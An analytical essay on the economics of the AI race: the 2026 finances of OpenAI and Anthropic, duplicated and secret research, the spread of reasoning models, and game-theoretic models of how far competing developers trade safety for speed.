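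OpenAI's revenue has stopped growing, at least for now. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below plan. Its operating loss for the latest quarter was $13.5 billion. According to a Chinese business report, 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it forecast early in the year.

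Investors still paid a high price for Anthropic. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's share offering on 19 November raised a record $81 billion and valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its last private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

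Anthropic has signed agreements to spend $900 billion on computing, including $70 billion within twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, so at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue. Tully looked at seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount.

Such contracts affect the stopping rule. A company that has to pay for a data centre whether or not it uses it will keep searching at almost any level of confidence, because another day's work costs little extra. How long it searches therefore won't reveal what it believes. A planner who inherited the data centre would also keep searching, so if this is overinvestment, the company made the mistake when it signed the contract.

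### What executives say about underinvesting

Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, said in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". According to Kiplinger's collection of such remarks, his reason was that the company could find other uses for its long-lived infrastructure. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, said on 12 October 2026 that a company has to invest ahead of need, because "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

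Pichai's reason is sound but limited. If a company can get half its money back by using its equipment for something else, the cost of a unit of effort in the example falls to $5 million, and it is right for both the company and the planner to continue until confidence falls to 2.5%. But Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as saying that about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter went into servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. Spare computing power would also be worth much less if every company had too much of it at once. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described how this might happen, saying that the builders of railways and fibre-optic networks had taken on too much debt and that many went out of business when demand was slow to arrive.

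Pichai was also talking about the risk to Alphabet. If AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the two firms that rushed, the head of each company could truthfully say that underinvesting is the greater risk, and the industry could still be spending too much.

Some executives have come close to saying that the AI race is leading to too much investment. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in December 2025 that competition between companies, and with authoritarian states, creates "a lot of pressure to push things". On 1 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he was not worried about his own company's building plans, but added, "I am worried about the world's compute buildout plans". He mentioned new companies promising enormous amounts of computing power without the revenue or customers to support it. Altman's view resembles the pattern in the study of bubbles, where each firm's backers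 think the others will lose.

### Is it a race, or just demand?

The simplest alternative explanation is that customers want more AI than companies can supply. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. By October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was saying much the same about Google, according to the Chinese financial news report *谷歌CEO：算力天天不够用，哪来的AI泡沫？* (华尔街见闻). But he also said that Google would give up some short-term profit to stay at the frontier.

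Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they present their results. In October, executives at Amazon and Google did not mention it at all. Executives have reasons to talk to shareholders about sales instead, but their silence gives little reason to think that the largest spenders are betting mainly on a decisive lead.

Demand for cloud computing is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because AI developers are among the biggest customers. Anthropic, for example, has computing contracts with companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. If investors fund Anthropic because they hope it will win a race, the money it spends on computing power appears as demand in its suppliers' accounts.

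Sales to customers outside the industry are therefore better evidence, and Anthropic's are strong. It now has 11,900 business customers that each pay over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned about $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing, up from 67 cents at the end of 2025. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, proposed a similar test in January 2026. He said a telltale sign of a bubble would be people talking only about technology firms and not about benefits elsewhere.

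Strong sales today don't guarantee that the next trillion dollars spent on data centres will earn a return. Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, expects the boom to end with a great deal of American capital destroyed, because cheap Chinese models will turn AI into a commodity. Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, put this to Porat, who answered that demand was so strong that Alphabet was short of capacity. Both could be right, since Porat was describing current demand and Wood was making a long-run prediction. In the terms used earlier, Wood thinks rivals can copy the discovery, so there is no prize for coming first.

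Total spending is poor evidence of what a company believes, so it can't settle the question either. Suppose companies are spending $100 billion a year more than ordinary sales will ever justify, and that this buys a hazard rate of 0.2 a year if a decisive lead is possible. By the stopping rule, the extra spending makes sense if the chance of the prize multiplied by its value is at least $500 billion, so a 5% chance of $10 trillion would be enough. But a small, ordinary error in a sales forecast could also lead to $100 billion of extra spending.

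What companies do when their circumstances change would be more revealing.

| What happens | If demand explains the spending | If a race for a decisive lead explains it |
|---|---|---|
| A company's sales fall well short of plan | It cuts its building plans | It keeps building for as long as it can raise money |
| A rival builds more, but the company's own orders don't change | It keeps to its plans | It changes its plans |
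| New capacity comes into use | Paying customers use most of it | Research and training use most of it |
| The price of renting computing power falls | It builds less | It buys more for its own research |

None of these tests is perfect. A rival's new data centre may be a sign of growing demand, which would give even a company that wasn't racing a reason to build. Research and training also produce the models that customers will pay for next year. And in several of the rows, a race for ordinary market share, which Karpf thinks is happening, would look the same as a race for a decisive lead.

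OpenAI's disappointing autumn is the nearest thing so far to the first test. Its sales are 20% below plan, but it still expects to use up $40 billion of cash in 2027, only a little less than this year. This looks more like racing than responding to demand, although a company that expected its sales to recover soon might do the same. Its investors have been more cautious. OpenAI has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by 6 November it had raised only about $11 billion.

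## Secrecy and duplicated work

The estimates of overinvestment above mostly assume that firms see one another's failures immediately, but AI companies usually see only one another's products. A company that gives up on a training method after six months has no duty to tell anyone, and a rival may then spend six months on the same method.

In economics, duplication means several firms trying the same approach. It can be useful, because a second team may succeed where the first failed, or finish sooner. It is wasteful when a planner with all the firms' knowledge would not have funded it.

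### What a second attempt adds

Suppose one attempt at a discovery has a 30% chance of success. If two firms make independent attempts, both fail 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), so at least one succeeds 51% of the time. If the attempts are identical, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 30%.

Rivals often fall between these extremes because they rely on the same doubtful premise. Suppose the premise has a 50% chance of being true, and each attempt succeeds 60% of the time if it is true and never if it is false. Each attempt alone still has a 30% chance of success, and the chance that at least one of two succeeds is 50% × (1 − 0.4²), or 42%.

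| How the two attempts are related | Chance that at least one succeeds | What the second attempt adds | Second firm's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 51% | 21 points | 25.5% |
| Same doubtful premise | 42% | 12 points | 21% |
| Identical | 30% | Nothing | 15% |

These simple calculations assume each firm is equally likely to come first. The second firm's chance of winning is always larger than what it adds to the chance that anyone succeeds, because it sometimes wins when the first firm would have succeeded anyway. This gap grows as the firms' attempts become more alike, so a winner-take-all race rewards imitation even when it doesn't make success more likely.

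Adding more firms doesn't solve the problem of a shared premise. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 97% if the attempts are independent, but at most 50% if they all rely on the same premise.

A failed attempt is also evidence against the premise. If the first firm fails, the chance that the premise is true falls from 50% to 29%, and the second firm's chance of success falls from 30% to 17%. Suppose the discovery is worth $1,000 million and an attempt costs $200 million. A second firm that didn't know about the failure would go ahead, but one that knew would stay out, because a 17% chance is worth about $170 million.

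### Choosing where to search

Rivals can avoid some duplication if they can see where the others are looking. In *Rivals' Search for Buried Treasure*, Chatterjee and Evans (2004) study two firms that each choose between two projects in every period and can see each other's past choices. Exactly one project is the right one. If the projects differ only in their chance of being right, the firms choose as a planner would.

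An invented example shows why a planner and the firms can agree. Project A has a 60% chance of being the right one, project B has a 40% chance, and a firm working on the right project has a 10% chance of success in each period. If both firms work on A, the chance that one of them succeeds in the first period is 11.4%, compared with 10% if they split up. A planner who looked one period ahead would therefore put both on A. Each firm would also choose A, because it has a 5.7% chance of winning if it joins its rival there and only a 4% chance if it works alone on B. After two periods of failure on A, A is no longer the likelier project, and both the planner and the firms would prefer to split up.

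The agreement can fail if, for example, the projects also differ in cost. Chatterjee and Evans find that there may then be too much or too little duplication.

Rivals do much worse when they can't avoid duplicating each other's work. In *Duplicative search*, Matros and Smirnov (2016) imagine two people hunting for treasure on an island. If they can't avoid searching the same ground, competition uses up everything they could have gained. If they can avoid each other even to a limited extent, and the island is small enough, they search all of it and both expect a profit.

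Having fewer competitors is not a clear improvement. According to *The road not taken* (Letina, 2016), a merger reduces duplication but also the variety of projects firms develop, while more intense competition increases variety. Parallel work may also help rivals learn. *Racing To Invest?*, a study of drug discovery, found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals were getting results.

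Both treasure-hunt models assume that the treasure exists. If it might not, firms also have to worry about digging where someone has already found nothing.

### Hidden dead ends

A firm that reaches a dead end has a reason to keep quiet about it, because a rival still working on the same project can't compete with it elsewhere. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) models two firms that start on a risky project that may be a dead end. Each can switch to a safe but less valuable project. Each firm can see its rival's successes, but not its dead ends or which project it is working on. A firm that finds a dead end therefore switches to the safe project without telling its rival, and has that project to itself until the rival switches too.

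Because of this secrecy, the rival keeps working on a project that the other firm already knows to be hopeless. A firm may also leave a good project too early. It expects its rival to announce any success, so it takes a long silence as a sign that the rival has found a dead end and left.

If q is the probability at the start that the risky project is good, and λ is the rate at which the rival gets results of either kind, a firm that has seen nothing after time t has a confidence of

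q / (1 + (1 − q)λt).

In this model, a dead end takes as long to find as a success, so a firm learns nothing from its own lack of results. The slower firm loses confidence sooner because its faster rival's silence is stronger evidence of a dead end.

In a draft of the paper, Akcigit and Liu (2013) illustrated the model with rough figures for the drug industry. The risky project starts with a 17% chance of being good, and the faster firm gets results at a rate of 6.5% a month. After three years of silence, the slower firm's confidence falls to about 6% under the formula, and it moves to the safe project. On average, the two firms spend 14.9 firm-years on risky research for each successful drug, compared with 11 if they shared their findings. Not sharing raises the cost per drug from $382 million to $499 million.

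Secrecy destroys 12% to 13% of the value that the firms could have created together, and almost all of this loss comes from work on known dead ends. The loss hardly depends on how good the safe project is, as long as it is worth more than it costs. A firm gains nothing by hiding a dead end if the safe project is worth nothing, but if the project is worth even one dollar more than it costs, the firm prefers to hide the dead end and the loss is already 12%.

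Akcigit and Liu suggest paying firms to report dead ends, through a mediator who collects the money from the rival. When the safe project is worth $10 million more than it costs, payments of $4.7 million to the slower firm and $1.8 million to the faster one would be enough to recover $22 million. They don't present this as a practical scheme, and it requires firms to prove that a project is a dead end. Selling the information directly would be even harder, because a buyer can't judge it without seeing it and has no reason to pay afterwards.

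In AI, it would be hard to prove that a training method can't work, because a failure may instead come from a programming error or too little computing power. But AI companies have the same motive as the firms in the model to keep quiet about failures. Each has many other projects to turn to and would rather its rivals didn't work on them too.

### Announcing success or hiding it

Secrecy about failure can also help, since people who don't know that others have failed may keep trying for longer. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, ask how someone offering a prize for a discovery that may be impossible should use this effect. The organiser needs only one success, and chooses whether to announce a success immediately and whether to give the whole prize to the first to succeed or share it equally among everyone who succeeds before the deadline.

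The organiser's obvious choice is to announce success and reward only the winner. Changing just one of these doesn't help. If the organiser hides success but still rewards only the winner, contestants worry that somebody has already won. If the organiser announces success but shares the prize, each contestant has less to gain, and some will keep working after someone has made the discovery.

Combining secrecy with a shared prize can work better. A contestant who has failed for years in a hidden contest does not know whether the others have failed too. If they have, the discovery may be impossible. If somebody has succeeded, it is certainly possible, and the contestant can still win a share of the prize. This second possibility keeps the contestant going, but only because the organiser shares the prize.

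With two contestants, the hidden contest is better whenever

λW/2 > c,

which means that a contestant would carry on for half the prize if it knew that the other had succeeded. With N contestants, hiding and sharing is best if λW/N is greater than c, and announcing success and rewarding only the winner is best if λW/2 is less than c. In between, the organiser should share the prize and keep quiet until a certain number have succeeded. (Halac and colleagues prove this for contests in which an earlier success never earns less than a later one.)

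The earlier example, with a 50% prior, λ = 0.2, c = $10 million and W = $1,000 million, easily meets the condition for two firms. By Halac and colleagues' formulas, the firms in a public winner-take-all contest each give up after 7.4 years without success. In a hidden contest with a shared prize, they continue for 11.5 years, which raises the chance that somebody makes the discovery from 47.4% to 49.5%.

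But hiding success also raises the firms' average spending from $97 million to $160 million, partly because one firm may keep working after the other has succeeded. A planner who counted the firms' costs would choose the hidden contest only if the discovery was worth about $3 billion or more to society, roughly three times the prize. If everyone were certain that the discovery was possible, hiding success would have no advantage.

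Nobody designs the AI race, and it could end up combining secrecy with a winner-take-all prize. The interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models for internal use and four expected public release. If the winner takes all, a company that suspects its rivals of hiding a decisive advance has less reason to continue, because it may already have lost.

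### When secrecy encourages more work

Secrecy has the opposite effect if one player's success does not hurt the other. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) models two players who take turns in a search like the one Keller and colleagues studied, where a risky option that works can benefit both. Each player sees the other's choices but not the other's payoffs.

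When results are public, the players again test too little. Renault and colleagues prove that the players test at least as much when results are private, and may test more. A player who keeps testing might already have succeeded, and that possibility encourages the other to test too. Each player therefore has a reason to keep testing partly to encourage the other.

Suppose a test costs $1 million and, if the option works, has a 20% chance of paying $10 million. The players value a dollar in the next period at 90 cents today. Under the model's formulas, players who see each other's results stop when their confidence that the option works falls below 26%. If results are private, a player will continue down to about 20% if this persuades the other to test once more. A planner acting for both would stop at about 18%.

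However, secrecy can also lead to too many tests. In the equilibria that Renault and colleagues consider most plausible, if the players don't randomise, they run at least roughly as many failed tests before both give up as the planner would choose, and at most twice as many.

Secrecy can make AI companies work more or work less, depending on whether several of them can profit from the same method or only the first to succeed can.

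### When firms reveal partial success

A company can also succeed partway, and then has to decide whether to reveal it. In Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, two firms must complete a first stage, which may be impossible, before they can work on a second. A firm that discloses a solution to the first stage collects a reward for it but lets its rival use it too. (In Choi's model, mentioned earlier, the follower always learns of the leader's progress.)

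Firms that solve the first stage early disclose their solution, because the rival might solve it soon anyway and claim part of the reward. Firms that solve it later keep the solution secret, because by then the rival is close to giving up and the news would keep it in the race. If a firm has found nothing after a certain time, it quits.

In Song and Zhao's numerical example, the first stage has an 80% chance of being possible and takes a year on average if it is. The reward is 1 for the first stage and 0.2 for the second, and research costs 0.8 a year. Firms disclose a success that comes in the first five weeks, hide one that comes in the next ten weeks, and then quit. If research costs 0.2 a year, they disclose any success that comes in the first sixteen months, but the hiding period still lasts about ten weeks.

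Competition can reduce total research. With the higher cost, two firms give up after a combined 0.59 firm-years of research, whereas a single firm would have continued for 0.69. Each quits early because it fears the other has secretly solved the first stage. With the lower cost, two firms do slightly more research than one.

Firms have a reason to disclose only if the first reward is large enough. Song and Zhao assume that it is, meaning that the first reward multiplied by the hazard rate of the first stage is greater than the second reward multiplied by the hazard rate of the second. This condition would probably not hold for a company that expects an enormous prize from superintelligence, unless the company thought the last stage would take extremely long.

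Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where the final product is known to be possible. Firms hide a useful new technology if the prize is very large and the law strongly protects firms that were already using a technology in secret when a rival patented it. With a more moderate prize, they patent and license the technology, and the final product arrives sooner.

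AI companies can collect the first reward by selling a model without explaining how they made it. Their customers and rivals then learn what is possible, but not how to do it.

### How much AI companies publish

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world (*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2025). Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, later predicted that everyone would come to see open-sourcing AI as unwise. Other observers noticed that companies became more secretive at about the time their models became commercially useful.

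Several developers, including Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, still release open-weight models. Most of these releases contain only the finished model, without the data or source code used to make it. A rival can use the model and build on it, but does not learn from it which methods the developer tried and rejected.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores AI developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models after release. The drop may overstate how much disclosure declined, because the 2025 edition added new questions and scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

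The companies also differ widely in transparency. Stanford University (2025) sorts the 13 developers into groups that scored around 75, 35 and 15. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Meta and OpenAI fell from the two highest scores in 2023 to the two lowest in 2025 among the six companies scored every year, while Anthropic rose from fifth to second. The index also covers topics such as risk and economic impact, so a high score doesn't mean a company publishes its training methods.

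Conference papers are more direct evidence about methods. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. The papers companies did publish were better documented than before, possibly because the work they described no longer gave a competitive edge.

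### How similar the methods are

As far as outsiders can tell, the leading companies train their models in much the same way, with pretraining and then reinforcement learning. Nearly all use some version of the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Their methods differ in many details, such as the choice of data and how they grade answers, and most of the secrecy concerns these details.

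The companies are therefore closest to the middle row of the table of attempts. If the recipe can lead to AGI, several companies improve the odds, because one may get a detail right that the others miss. If it can't, they will all fail, and a fifth or sixth company adds very little.

Some funded companies are working on alternatives to transformer-based language models. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, announced in 2024 that it had raised $230 million to build models that understand three-dimensional space. Liquid AI, which develops alternatives to the transformer, raised $250 million the same year. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on world models, which learn how the physical world behaves.

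The $480 million that World Labs and Liquid AI raised is a large sum for start-ups, but it is less than one day's capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in late 2026. Much of that spending serves ordinary customers, and a new idea may be cheap to test at first. Even so, the gap suggests that the industry is exploring one approach far more thoroughly than any other.

Companies may be right to all work on language models. In the example with two projects, both firms should start with the one more likely to succeed, and the recent progress of language models is a good reason to favour them. The danger is that companies will all stay with this approach after the evidence turns against it, as Das and Klein's model predicts for weaker firms.

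### How reasoning models spread

OpenAI's reasoning models show how quickly rivals can match a success once they know about it. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of the first one, o1, and reported that it improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. OpenAI didn't publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

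| Date | Company | Reasoning model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | 130 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, came closest to matching o1. According to its technical report, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1 and described how it had trained the model, which gave later imitators much more information than OpenAI had.

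The 130 days between o1-preview and R1 don't show how long it takes to copy an idea from scratch, because DeepSeek had published R1's reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. Other companies had probably been working on reasoning too. They may have learned from OpenAI's announcement mainly that the approach was worth more investment, which is the encouragement that Choi described.

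Rivals may also have learned directly from OpenAI's models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. That might explain some of DeepSeek's speed, although OpenAI had hidden the part of o1's output most useful for training.

Releasing a similar model is also easier than gaining the full benefit of reasoning models. By nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic's overall progress sped up only about a year after OpenAI's. OpenAI's lead in reasoning models therefore lasted between four months and a year, depending on whether it ended with the first comparable product or when Anthropic's progress sped up.

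### The failures that outsiders don't see

DeepSeek duplicated existing work when it matched o1, but it already knew that a reasoning model could work. Its version also gave users a cheaper alternative that they could run themselves. This kind of copying reduces the prize for coming first, but it doesn't waste effort on something impossible.

When a company unknowingly repeats a rival's failure, the duplication leaves almost no trace. A failed training run doesn't lead to a product, and its cost disappears into the company's total spending. To identify the duplication, outsiders would need to know what both companies tried, when they tried it, and whether the second would have gone ahead had it known the first one's results. Each company has only half of this information.

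News of success spreads more easily than news of failure. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* reports that researchers mentioned commercial pressure, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting as reasons why AI capabilities might spread. People leak and boast about milestones much more than about failed methods.

DeepSeek made a rare exception when its report on R1 described two methods that had not worked well. One rewarded the model for individual steps in its reasoning. The other was a tree search like those that had helped computers master Go. DeepSeek added that its failure didn't prove the methods couldn't work. A rival that read this had reason to be more doubtful of them, but might still have thought them worth another attempt.

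Employees who change jobs probably spread more knowledge of failed methods than reports do. Someone who spent a year on a method that failed can steer a new employer away from it without sharing any code. If so, companies that hire from one another should repeat fewer of each other's mistakes, and much of the hidden duplication in AI may be between the United States and China.

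## What race models predict about safety

A company that builds a system it can't control may harm everyone, including its rivals, whereas repeating a rival's failed experiment wastes the company's own money. The classic models of research races leave out the danger of an uncontrolled system, because the worst that can happen to a firm in them is to pay for the race and lose it. Models of AI races include this danger and are used to study how much safety developers will give up to get ahead. In nearly all of them, somebody is certain to succeed.

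### Giving up safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

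A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s·e. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

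s = μ / (e·n),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

If μ and e are both 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 50%, while five teams would each choose 20%. Adding three teams therefore raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. Halving the enmity e would make two teams fully safe. A larger μ also makes the race safer, because skill then affects the result more and skimping on safety affects it less.

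The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with μ = 2 to show how the chance of disaster depends on what the teams know.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

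A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so disasters happen when every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and if it leads the second team by Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety to overtake it. Two strong teams with nearly equal capabilities will therefore race dangerously.

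There are exceptions. If μ and e are both 0.5, the chance of disaster with two teams is lower when all capabilities are public (67%) than when each team knows only its own (78%). Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

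In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would lead to it. That is less true now that the leading companies can compare benchmark scores, which are very close. In the model, the danger is greatest when the lead is narrow and public.

### When it helps to know a rival's position

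The strongest team always wins in that model, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their version, two states compete, and a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m·d)),

where e is now the mathematical constant and m is what they call decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, a state has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, a 73% chance if m is 5 and a 98% chance if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues'.

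Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety then raises the odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes the race safer. If two states learn that they are far apart, both can be careful, because the laggard is unlikely to catch up. If they learn that they are close, both sacrifice safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive. In the case they plot, publishing both states' capabilities makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

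Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm of secrecy with the race to build intercontinental missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 of the missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The model predicts that the race would have been calmer if both sides had known the true numbers. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose such cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are not a test of it.

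They also suggest that decisiveness is low early in a project, when nobody is sure what will work. But m, like Roussel and colleagues' σ, measures uncertainty about who will win rather than about whether anyone can win.

### Racing at a loss

Competition can also keep developers in a race they expect to end badly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a fixed budget between speed and safety. As more firms join, each moves money from safety to speed. Above a critical number, all firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

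Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out this logic for two players who must decide when to deploy AGI. Let W be the value of the prize, s the chance that the AGI is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each player and I the cost of deploying. (Tan writes W as V and s as π.) If the winner takes everything, the two players can expect

leader: sW − (1 − s)D − I

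follower: −(1 − s)D.

The catastrophe harms both players equally, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better than following whenever W is greater than I/s, however large D is. But leading is profitable only if W is greater than (I + (1 − s)D)/s. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region.

Suppose that s is 80%, deploying costs $20 billion and a catastrophe would cost each player $400 billion. A player would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than $25 billion, but expects to make money only if it is worth more than $125 billion. With a prize of $100 billion, the leader expects to lose $20 billion and the follower $80 billion, so both rush to lead. If a catastrophe cost twice as much, players would race at an expected loss for any prize between $25 billion and $225 billion, a wider range than before.

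This result depends on what happens if a player waits. In Tan's comparison, the rival deploys at the same moment with an equally dangerous system, so waiting avoids none of the risk. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, the player in the example would compare a loss of $20 billion with zero and would wait. If it meant that the rival deployed a year later, after more safety research, the expected harm from a catastrophe would also differ between deploying and waiting. Tan acknowledges that in a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where players choose whether to start a race, both may hold back if the possible catastrophe is bad enough. In Tan's model, the players are already racing and each assumes the other won't stop.

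Sharing the prize would help, because a follower with a share would have less reason to rush. In the example, a follower's share of about 44% would make the players wait until deployment was worthwhile for them jointly. A penalty on the leader for deploying an unsafe system could do the same, but it would have to be twice the loss each player would suffer in the catastrophe. Tan concedes that no company or state could post that much money as security.

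### Trusting one's own safety work most

Players in the example agree about how safe the AGI would be. Tan also considers a developer who thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's. Leading then has an additional benefit, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

D × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety).

Suppose the developer thinks its own AGI would be safe with 80% probability and its rival's with 70%. If a catastrophe would cost $400 billion, the saviour premium is 10% of that, or $40 billion. This exceeds the $20 billion cost of deploying, so the developer would race even if the prize were worth nothing.

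The premium grows with D, so those most worried about a catastrophe may be the most eager to finish first. Two rivals can each believe their own system is safer, though at least one must be wrong.

A developer that correctly believes it is safer than its rival reduces the danger by going first, if the rival would otherwise have deployed. But its decision to race may also make the rival hurry, and the formula omits this effect because it treats the rival's safety as fixed.

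### When rivals can respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other. The race has no finish line or final prize. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than a racing firm. Whenever the most capable system is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

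Suppose that at full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10%. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both firms slow down to the speed of safety, each firm's profits grow by 5% a year instead of 10%, a loss of 5 percentage points. If the leading firm slows down alone, it loses 10 percentage points of growth, half of the 20 that its own progress would have added.

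| Yearly hazard of disaster when capability is ahead of safety | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| Between 5% and 10% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

These invented numbers assume a constant hazard. If the hazard rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an average that gives racing the same value. In pacing, the leader keeps level with safety while the follower catches up, but a firm that starts too far ahead of safety may keep racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) derives the same three zones for a simpler game where each player is either always safe or always unsafe.

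In the middle zone, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described between states. Greater danger helps in this model because it can move the firms from the first zone to the second or third. In Tan's model, it does not affect the decision to deploy. The models differ because in this one a firm's restraint can reduce the danger and persuade its rival to hold back too.

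Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms can hide new systems for a time before deploying them, one firm can speed up and build a lead before its rival can respond. With a hazard of 5.5% a year and a discount rate of 15%, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can last only if rivals discover hidden work within about a year. With a hazard of 7%, that limit rises to more than four and a half years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within companies, such as METR, could speed up discovery.

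Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about openness. In their model, teams choose a level of safety once and can't respond to what a rival does, so knowing that a rival is close only makes them take more risks. Firms that keep watching each other can also use the information to check that a rival is still holding back. AI companies release new systems every few months and can change their plans between releases, so a model in which firms keep watching each other seems closer to their situation. Armstrong and colleagues' model may better describe a last rush before a decisive breakthrough.

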